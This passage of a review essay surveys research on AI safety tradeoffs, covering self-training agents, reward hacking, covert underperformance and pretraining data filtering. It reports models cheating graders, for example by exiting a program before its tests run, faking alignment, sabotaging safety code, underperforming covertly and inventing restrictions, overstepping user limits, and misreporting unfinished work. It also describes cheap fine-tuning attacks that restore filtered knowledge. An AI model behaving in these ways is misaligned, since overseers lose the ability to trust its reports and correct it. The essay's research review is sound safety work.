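These results agree with those of Shao and colleagues, but they don't test the trilemma. A test would need a second set of agents with the same training plus some outside correction, to see whether the correction prevented the decline. The agents' replies were also fairly harmful from the start, when they scored 3.6. The examples from Moltbook are even weaker evidence. In one, an agent invented a lobster religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined and wrote scripture for it. Nobody had measured those agents' safety beforehand, so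 the posts can't show that it had declined.

Wang and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy, none of which they tested:

- An outside checker, either a set of rules or a human reviewer, removes unsafe or false texts before the agents train on them.
- Every so many rounds, the system compares itself with its original version and goes back to a safe saved copy if it has drifted too far.
- The agents generate more varied texts, and developers regularly mix in some data from the outside world.
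- The agents forget old memories or delete low-quality and unsafe ones.

An outside checker or outside data would end the system's isolation, so these remedies give up one of the trilemma's three properties. This may be a small loss, because few developers have any reason to want complete isolation. A checker would still miss some things, including traits that one model can pass to another through text that looks harmless. Going back to a saved copy has the best evidence of these remedies, since Zhang and colleagues showed that it works for permission programs, provided the system tests the old copy under current conditions. More varied output could make both safe and unsafe texts more common. Forgetting could remove what an agent knows about safety along with everything else.

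### Model collapse

Self-generated data can also damage a model's abilities. In model collapse, models train repeatedly on their own output or that of earlier models, and what they produce becomes less accurate and less varied. Each generation learns from a limited sample, so it misses some rare content, and it copies the previous generation's errors.

Errors can build up when each model learns only from the previous model's output. Suppose the real average height in a population is 170 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and a model estimates the average from 100 people. The estimate is typically off by about 1 cm. The model then generates 100 heights around its estimate, the next model estimates the average from those alone, and so on. Each generation adds a new error of about 1 cm in a random direction. After 100 generations, the typical error is about 10 cm, as large as the standard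 deviation.

If each generation instead keeps the original 100 measurements and all the heights that earlier models generated, each new batch has a smaller effect on the total, and the errors it adds shrink in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. After 100 generations, the typical error is about 1.3 cm. Keeping the human data prevents the collapse in this example, although the estimate never becomes better than the first one.

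A system needs new information to improve on its original data, and recent training methods supply it in several ways. The K2 Team's synthetic exercises drew on pieces of real code. Absolute Zero runs every program, so an invented exercise can't enter the training data with a wrong answer. It also keeps its past exercises, shows the proposer a few of them and asks for something different. Without those examples, the average mathematics score was about 5 points lower. Wang and colleagues also recommend outside data to stop agents from settling on a narrow set of ideas.

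These precautions protect only the qualities they check. After training, Absolute Zero's coding model with 7 billion weights scored 72.6% on a standard mathematics test, up from 54.0%, so it had not collapsed. But it refused only one request for malicious software, down from 50 before training.

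## Does rewarding results make more capable models less trustworthy?

Absolute Zero's models lost some of their refusals because nothing in their training maintained them. Rewarding results can do more direct harm when the check on those results is flawed, because training then reinforces misconduct that passes the check. Byrnes's exchange rate suggests that developers routinely accept such misconduct in return for competence. Researchers have tested this claim by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning, and by repairing the flaws to see what changes.

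### How a flawed check teaches a model to cheat

For *Shallow Beliefs*, a study from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Jose and Stastny (2026) built 103 programming problems that a model could pass without solving. Suppose one of them asks for a program that finds the shortest route through a maze. The grader runs the model's program, then runs tests that compare its answers with the expected ones. It gives the reward unless something reports a failure. In Python, a single command ends a program at once and reports success. If the model puts that command ahead of the tests, none of them runs, no failure appears, and the model earns full reward for a program that can't solve any maze. Jose and Stastny had deliberately made some expected answers wrong, so correct programs failed, and their instructions to the model hinted at the trick.

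Cheating can come to dominate even when honest attempts are also rewarded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest attempts pass 10% of the time, and that one attempt in 100 cheats by ending the program early, which always passes. If each round of training reproduced the attempts that passed, the odds of cheating would rise tenfold per round, taking it from 1% of attempts to 9%, then 50%, then 91%. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, the odds would rise by only a ninth per round, so a flawed check again does the most damage on hard problems.

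Such flaws are common in real training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes several ways in which Xiaomi's MiMo model obtained published solutions. For example, when asked to repair a fault in an old piece of software, the model sometimes downloaded a newer version that already contained the repair and copied it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers made 305 fixes to their training tasks during a single run. Some of the public task collections they used had leaked the answers, for example by leaving the correct repair in a project's stored history.

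### Models before and after reinforcement learning

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of downloadable models. In each pair, developers made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, including mathematics and code. The researchers tested the models in eight situations where cheating would score well, including one where a sales agent can reach its quarterly quota only by recording sales that don't count. The second model cheated more often than the first in every pair, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The cheating rate rose by an average of 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others.

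Greater ability explains part of the increase, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the complicated tasks to cheat. The researchers also couldn't tell how much of the increase came from tricks that training had rewarded and how much from the style of reasoning that such training produces.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer computing jobs that they could do honestly. One job was to search a 50-megabyte log for certain entries. OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions hadn't mentioned, and copied it. Another job was to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero found that the checking program never opened the prediction model, so it submitted an empty file with made-up but plausible accuracy figures. The harder versions of the jobs offered the same opportunities to cheat but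 took about twice as many steps to do honestly.

| Model | Jobs done correctly | Cheating | Cheating on harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

DeepSeek gave V3 and R1-Zero the same pretraining, then trained V3 mainly on demonstrations and R1-Zero only by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero scored 3.4 points higher on the tasks but cheated 13.3 points more, which looks much like a tradeoff between capability and trustworthiness. But R1-Zero also missed the demonstrations, which may have taught V3 ordinary good conduct. Claude Opus 4.5, whose training combines reinforcement learning with other methods, completed the most tasks correctly and didn't cheat at all on the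 standard versions. If there is a tradeoff, its size varies greatly between training methods.

All 13 models cheated more on the harder versions, as expected from the arithmetic above. The increase for the two Claude models is small enough that it could be due to chance, but chance can't plausibly explain an increase in all 13.

### How cheating spread in Anthropic's study

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that learning to cheat on training tasks could change how a model behaves elsewhere. Cheating is therefore more than a problem of quality on the task itself. The researchers told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or in extra training documents, and then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew could be exploited.

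The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave on tests unrelated to the tasks it cheated on. It cooperated with people who had malicious aims. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to share its developers' values. When they had it work on a safety research project's code, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Nobody had trained it to do any of this. Safety training on ordinary conversations then made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

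A likely explanation is that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with dishonest people, so rewarding a model for cheating strengthens other dishonest traits too. That suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers add a line to the model's instructions during training saying that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but it no longer disobeys anyone by cheating. In Anthropic's study, this reduced the wider misconduct by 75% to 90%, although the model cheated more than 99% of the time. Preventing the cheating also reduced it, as did more varied safety training.

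Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. They tested whether it would blackmail someone who was about to install a monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking securities law. They combined these with eight other measures into a score from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. Models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that cheated just as much but had the added line in their instructions scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

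The remedy has limits. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny also tried using 56,000 invented documents to teach the model beforehand that cheating was compatible with good conduct. The model came to express that view, but after it learned to cheat it scored worse, between 0.37 and 0.55. Even where the added line works, users still get a model that has learned to pass tests without doing the work.

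### What it costs to close the loopholes

Developers can also reduce the cheating by repairing the tasks. Thaman moved the answer files out of the models' reach, checked the intermediate steps, and protected the files that affected grading. Cheating fell from 6.5% of jobs to 0.8%. The share of jobs done correctly went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Thaman made these changes to a test of finished models, but repairs during training have given similar results. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) used a second model to fix flawed checks while a model with 4 billion weights trained on them. The trained model kept its coding ability, and its written reasoning still matched its code. Punishing the model whenever a monitor suspected cheating worked less well. It either taught the model to give deceptive explanations or penalised correct programs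 that the monitor had misjudged. *Countdown-Code* (2026) adds the simple precaution of keeping the checking program in files that the model can't edit.

In these cases, developers didn't have to make models less capable to make them more honest. A model that earns its reward by skipping the work isn't practising the skill, so the same flaw can damage both its competence and its honesty. Fixing the flaw depends on people or programs recognising the loopholes. The MiMo developers had a dedicated agent attack their tasks until it could find no more exploits, but this catches only the exploits that such an agent can find. Thaman expects each round of repairs to achieve less as models discover subtler loopholes.

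### Learning what the grader wants

Besides learning specific tricks, a model might learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026).

The researchers made two copies of each version. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader prefers one way of writing loops in Python and that OpenAI's leadership prefers another, and the second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy uses the first style in 70% of its programs and the second copy uses it in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that paid no attention to either preference would have a gap of about zero.

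The gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, stayed small. The grader's influence on the model's honesty also grew. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it needed the tool to finish. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or completion. This belief had much less effect on the early version.

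This is good evidence that reinforcement learning itself changes a model's behavior, because the versions differed mainly in how much of it they had received. But the evidence comes from one run, before OpenAI had given the model any safety training, so the released o3 may have behaved differently. The training was also aimed at general ability, and a run with better checks might not have had the same effect.

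### GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was unusually bad at helping with safety research. It abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. To test this, they took coding jobs and changed only names, comments and documentation, so that the same job looked like either safety research or research on making models more capable (OpenAI, 2026, *Covert Underperformance on Safety Research Tasks*). Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

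Open refusals explained little of this. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the gap narrowed from 6 points to 5 when OpenAI left out the runs in which Astra refused. Leaving out those where its written reasoning included a decision to withhold help brought the gap to 4.7. It fell to 0.75 only when OpenAI left out every run whose reasoning contained any ethical doubt, however brief. Doubt and poor work therefore went together, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other, since excluding those runs may also have removed the jobs that looked most sensitive.

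The gap was close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points by the end, which suggests that something in that stage produced it. OpenAI found one grader that, in certain tests, rewarded covert half-effort more than either open refusal or full completion. It also found a set of fine-tuning examples that made the model more likely to invent restrictions on what it was allowed to do. Subtracting the effect of those examples from the finished model's weights closed the gap, but other experiments did not show that the examples alone were responsible. Repeating the training with only the suspect grader corrected would give a clearer answer.

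OpenAI favours excessive caution as the explanation. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by 50%. Marcus Williams, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, suggests that Astra finds safety research tasks suspicious but doesn't want to refuse them openly. Such research often involves writing attacks or training models to evade monitors, which can look like misuse. Another researcher, Neel Nanda, replied that an aligned model would simply tell the user that it didn't want to help. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, though it couldn't exclude motives that never appeared in the model's written reasoning.

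If excessive caution is the cause, Astra is an example of training against misuse making a model less candid with its own developers, and a poor example of competence making a model less honest. Sol presumably also went through extensive reinforcement learning, since OpenAI trains its reasoning models that way, but it didn't develop the gap.

### Do the most capable models cheat most?

Rewarding results does not make more capable models less trustworthy, according to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a comparison that the AI security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable public models, had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Fakti.bg reported in *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

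These figures show that more capable models don't always cheat more. They can't isolate the effect of training data, because companies also differ in model size, amount of reinforcement learning, care over checks, and safety training. In a hypothetical case, if a company's heavier use of reinforcement learning raised its cheating rate by 10 percentage points and its better checks lowered it by 15, its model would cheat 5 points less than a rival's, even though the extra reinforcement learning had increased its cheating.

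The rates also depend on the test. On CheatBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released in autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best result, an 11% chance of cheating, and the next-best model had a 39% chance, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

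Even a low rate of cheating may matter in practice. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues that agents get chances to cheat many times a day. At 0.8% per chance, an agent with 100 independent chances would have a 55% probability of cheating at least once. But Gray Swan designed its scenarios to be tempting, so the rate per ordinary chance could be lower.

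Comparing models from one company removes some of the differences between developers, and OpenAI's newer models have been more trustworthy in one case and less in another. OpenAI tested whether models given difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was better at complex tasks but more likely to exceed its users' limits and less reliable in describing what it had done. OpenAI cancelled its release, as Digital Trends reported in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

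Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while encouraging it to push through obstacles. The two aims conflict because training that rewards persistence can also reward ignoring a restriction. But the later GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, so by its own measures OpenAI had at least recovered the balance.

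### Greenblatt and Hubinger on current models

These tests mostly leave out long, difficult work that is hard to check. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt described his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on such work. They skipped the hard parts of large jobs and then presented the work as finished. On very difficult tasks, they often cheated without making it clear. Their write-ups sometimes convinced a second AI reviewing the work, even when he had told it to look for that kind of cheating. Yet when he asked Opus 4.5 whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted at once that it hadn't.

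Greenblatt thinks the models have learned a loose set of habits that make their work look successful, not that they have a hidden plan. He thinks this happens mainly because developers reward hard-to-check work according to how good it appears. The check is flawed here too, but hiding an answer file can't fix it. His evidence comes from his own use of the models, and he acknowledges that he gives them harder and less typical work than most users do. In some of his examples, it is also unclear whether a model was dishonest or just incapable. But he was looking where reward hacking would be hardest to measure, and Anthropic's published assessments had led him to expect much better conduct.

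He thought there was about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks of similar difficulty relative to the models' ability. Customers don't want software that only looks finished, so companies have a commercial reason to fix the behaviour. He was much less hopeful about work on which human experts disagree, which includes much of AI safety research.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic took a more favourable view of current models five months earlier. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most of them "pretty well aligned". He accepts that reward hacking in training can produce serious misconduct, but regards the cases so far as the easy kind, because the models write down their bad reasoning and people can see what went wrong. Greenblatt's reports weaken the claim that people can see what went wrong in long tasks, where they may not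 notice that a model skipped something.

Hubinger is more worried about training on tasks that involve influencing the world over months or years, such as running a company. Like Byrnes, he expects rewards for success on such tasks to favour models that seek resources and power. Enough of this training could turn a model that imitates various characters into an agent with lasting goals. Such an agent would have a reason to become deceptively aligned, as he and his colleagues described in 2019, and rewards for results would then stop correcting its goals. At the start of 2024, Hubinger gave this a 20% to 25% chance of becoming a catastrophic problem, the highest chance he gave any of the three routes to misalignment he considered.

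Rewarding steps that a person approves, instead of results, is meant to remove that incentive. The cheating experiments don't show whether Hubinger's forecast is right, because their tasks were far shorter. Thaman gave the agents 15 minutes per task, and Jose and Stastny trained their model on single programming problems. Hubinger thought in November 2025 that developers had done little training on long-term goals but were moving towards it. He pointed to Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business, as the kind of task that would reward seeking power and resources if developers used it for training.

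## Does removing dangerous material make a model less able?

Repairing a reward changes how a model behaves, but not what it knows. A developer worried about misuse can instead remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. Researchers can measure how this affects the model's abilities by training the same model with and without the material. In the experiments so far, filtered models have done about as well as unfiltered ones on general tests. They have lost ability mainly in the removed subject, and a little in neighbouring ones.

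### From keyword lists to single tokens

The simplest filter discards any document that contains too many terms from a list, such as "pathogen". It needs little enough compute to run on hundreds of millions of documents, but it can't distinguish a weapons manual from a hospital leaflet. Instead of discarding every flagged document, developers can therefore send them to a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely each one is to be dangerous, and remove those that score above a chosen threshold.

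Wherever developers set the threshold, the filter misses some dangerous documents and removes some harmless ones. Recall is the share of dangerous documents that it catches, and precision is the share of removed documents that are dangerous. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report a classifier for hazardous biology with 98% recall but only 44% precision. In a collection of a million documents, 10,000 of them dangerous, a filter with those scores would remove 9,800 dangerous documents and about 12,500 harmless ones, and would miss 200 dangerous ones. A higher threshold would keep more of the harmless text but let more of the dangerous text through.

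People can also disagree about the labels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that whether a text is harmful depends on its context, and that the many languages on the internet and cultural biases in moderation make this harder to judge.

Removing a whole document is wasteful when only a sentence is at issue. For example, an article about growing vegetables without soil might mention food poisoning once. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore trained a classifier to label each token. It uses the text before and after each token, because the meaning of a word like "virus" depends on whether the article is about medicine or computers. Developers can then replace the flagged tokens with a placeholder, or leave them visible but not train the model to predict them. The second method keeps the surrounding text coherent but lets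 the model learn a little from the flagged tokens.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested document filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens and tried to remove "proxy" knowledge, meaning fairly harmless facts close to those needed to make a biological weapon. One test question asks which mutations researchers saw when a bird flu virus began to spread through the air between mammals.

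Another language model drew up the keyword list from 24,453 scientific documents. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of the keywords to be flagged. The strong filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage with more specialist text. The weak filter worked the same way in the main stage, but in the final stage it sent flagged documents to a classifier and removed only 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so they repeated some documents.

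The standard test of this knowledge, WMDP-Bio, is multiple choice, and always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version and lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, lowered scores slightly further.

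O'Brien and colleagues found no loss from filtering on tests of common sense and reading, or on 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad exam for language models. But they stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the WMDP-Bio questions right, and their models were weaker than others of the same size, so they would not have seen a loss that appears only in stronger models. They also warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

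### Removing medicine from a model's training

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights to see how the effect changes with size. They removed medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities, which models this small don't have, and tried to keep biology.

They measured the effect as a slowdown. With token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing. With document filtering, it did only as well as one trained with about a 30th. Both methods worked better on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend for document filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights and suggested an explanation. A small model gets better at any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which it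 can do from the permitted text. A larger model's gains depend more on learning the subject itself, so it loses more when that subject is missing.

The largest models trained on filtered data scored near chance on medical entrance and licensing exams. Asked about bone cysts, one described them as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on other sciences or the humanities. When Rathi and Radford compared filters that reduced medical ability equally, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering whole documents.

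How much filtering harms a model's ability in other subjects depends on the quality of the labels. Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabeled some tokens and found that even a few extra errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, because a big enough model can still learn the permitted subjects from what is left. But the more aggressive filters, which removed up to half of all tokens, made the models worse in all subjects.

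A narrow filter can slightly improve a model's performance on distant subjects. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia after removing the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The filtered model became a little better at predicting general articles, because more of the training computation went to them, but worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. A stricter filter that also removed those three fields made the model even worse at them.

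### Who pays for the lost subject?

A model's average score across many subjects hides the loss to people who need the subject that developers removed. Protein language models, for example, learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, but the same predictions could help someone design a more dangerous virus.

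Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. Their narrowest filter removed the 0.11% of entries that were proteins from viruses that infect people. Their widest removed the 4.8% that were viral proteins or close relatives of them.

The researchers then compared the models' rankings of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 when the rankings agree perfectly. Without a filter, the correlation for viral proteins was 0.196 higher in the largest model than in the smallest. When they removed all viral proteins from the training data, the gain was 0.071, about a third as much. For other proteins, the gain was 0.232 without the filter and 0.231 with it. The filter would make the model much less useful to a vaccine researcher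 but would hardly affect someone studying human enzymes.

Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so the exact figures could vary between training runs. Most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had predicted best. Filters that removed only some viral families mainly affected predictions for those families, which suggests that the models learned little about one family from the others.

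The filtered models could still recover part of the lost performance from permitted data. Training the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins alone raised its correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap of 0.091 remained.

### How easily can someone put the knowledge back?

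Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and no company can recall the copies. To test such an attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their own models on 305 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards added after pretraining. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge.

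That resistance is impressive compared with other safeguards, but it is cheap to overcome. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack takes about 10 hours on a single H200 chip, or roughly $50. O'Brien and colleagues expected the data to be harder to get than the computing. Their documents and the accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would need rarer expertise. This argument is weaker for proteins, because most of the sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest model's predictions of viral proteins for $47 to $79 of computing. Larger models cost more to restore, so the price might become a real obstacle for much larger ones.

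Developers can also make the knowledge harder to relearn. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the data and periodically trained the model during pretraining to predict the unwanted text badly. For a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to bring it level with an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression made the model somewhat worse at predicting the permitted text, but this tradeoff improved as models grew.

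An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each based on the summary of a scientific paper, and their filtered models did well when the summary was in the prompt. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read and reason, so the models kept their general scores but could also use dangerous material supplied to them. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

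The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences for downloadable models but recommends combining it with others. A company that keeps its weights private has more control and could give a filtered model access to sensitive papers only when a trusted scientist is using it, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest.

### Weights that developers can remove

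A developer who filters training data must either give everybody the same model or pay to train several versions. Roland and colleagues designed a way to get several versions from one training run. Each layer of their model has a large core and a small module for each sensitive subject.

Suppose one module is for virology. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses both the core and the virology module. Training always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only half the time, so much of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. On ordinary text, training adjusts the core and occasionally switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without one. After training, the developer can switch the virology module off for the public and leave it on for approved laboratories.

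Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for private code. The model with modules matched five separately filtered models in the abilities it kept and lost, and took a fifth as much training. Its four modules can be on or off in any combination, giving 16 versions.

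The method also works better than filtering when labels are missing. With half the data unlabelled, filtering left a model as skilled at the removed subjects as an unfiltered model that had done 85% of its training. With the modules, the figure was 60%. Once a module has specialised in virology, unlabelled virology text tends to change that module more than it changes the core.

Shilov and colleagues had earlier reserved part of a model's weights for biology and then set them to zero. The resulting model had about the same general ability as an unfiltered model trained with 5% less computing. An attacker needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to restore the biology knowledge, the same as after strict filtering, but 50 steps for a model that had learned biology and then gone through "unlearning".

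Roland and colleagues tried only a small fine-tuning attack, with about half a million tokens. They don't know whether post-training would mix the subjects together again. If a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them into different modules.

### Marking dangerous text instead of deleting it

Another approach leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model but trains the model to use it only when given a signal. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, trained finished models further on biology text, with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. They then trained the models on the same hazardous questions with and without the marker, so that the models learned to give the dangerous answer when the marker was present and to refuse when it was absent. A company serving the model to the public never inserts the marker, so the model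 refuses. The method is similar to the inoculation prompting that reduced misconduct in Anthropic's study of reward hacking.

In a model with 14 billion weights, accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong. The average on the broader exam fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training the model only to refuse cut WMDP-Bio accuracy to 1.9%, but the broader exam average dropped to 47.9% because the model also refused harmless questions.

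Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it has knowledge of the dangerous subject. To test this, they varied the share of dangerous answers in the training data that were correct, from 30% to 100%. The models that kept more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing only hazardous questions, with a correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs.

Rathi and Radford's results seem to conflict with this. After token filtering, their model learned to refuse medical questions at twice the rate of an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. They think this is because the model only had to notice that a subject was unfamiliar. But the filtered models were bad at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model may not need to know a subject to refuse every question about it, but knowing virology helps it tell which virology questions to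 answer and which to refuse.

In one test that required written answers, the marked model still refused too often, declining 30% of ordinary virology questions, against 48% for the model trained only to refuse. Lee and colleagues compared marking with refusal training and unlearning, but not with filtering. Typing the marker into a question did not make the model reveal the dangerous knowledge. But that knowledge is still in the weights, so the method suits only companies that keep their weights private.

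### When toxic text helps

Removing insults and slurs works differently from removing virology. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained models with about 1 billion weights on clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text fixed and varied the 4chan posts from 0% to 25% of the total.

Models trained on more 4chan data were generally more toxic without intervention, but their toxicity was easier to reduce by steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a concept while it writes. Steering worked best when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. In the results below, an automatic rater scored toxicity from 0 to 100, and the error measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

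| Strength of steering | Clean data: toxicity | Clean data: error | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the mixed one raised error by about the same amount, but the mixed model was less than half as toxic. Li and colleagues explain that a model which has seen little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with other concepts, so suppressing toxicity damages those concepts too. Training on preferred answers also worked better on the mixed model, lowering toxicity to 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the clean model, but ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations barely benefited from the 4chan data.

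Results from small models and one kind of bad behaviour are weak evidence for a general rule. O'Brien and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why filtering biology worked but filtering toxicity backfired. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so a model can't easily reconstruct it without them. Being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request requires no special facts, so a model can pick up the tendency from almost any text, and some exposure may help developers teach it to stop.

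### One subject, the whole system, and a model's aims

In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) judge that removing harmful material may prevent complex dangers, such as help with weapons, better than simple ones, such as offensive text. They also write that safety and usefulness trade off, for example because the skills that make an AI a good programmer also help it attack computer systems. A developer can delete papers about hacking, but deleting the code that teaches a model to find faults in software would make it worse at programming, one of its most valuable uses.

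The size of the safety tax therefore depends mainly on how much the dangerous subject overlaps with the rest of the training data. Virology is a small and fairly separate part of most collections, so removing it takes away little ability outside biology. A filter that targets programming, or one that discards a large share of all text, would limit the model's abilities in general. Nobody has published a test at the scale of today's leading models, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experiments on pretraining data are expensive, slow and prone to error. Rathi and Radford warn that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter, which would reverse the favourable trend they found.

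None of these filters limits a model's skill in the way Byrnes says imitation does, and they do little about a model's own aims. The models that ended programs early to escape their tests needed only ordinary knowledge of Python. A planner that sought money and power would need to understand people, computers and institutions, and no developer could remove all of that knowledge from a useful model. Some researchers instead filter text about AI itself to change how a model behaves, but this controls which behaviour the data teaches, not which subjects the model knows.

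## Can synthetic data make a model safer without weakening it?

Filtering can only remove material from a model's training data, but developers who write new data, or have another model write it, can also add examples of the behavior they want, perhaps in the same texts that teach the model to reason. Supporters hope the same data can make a model both more capable and better aligned.

### Writing the data to order

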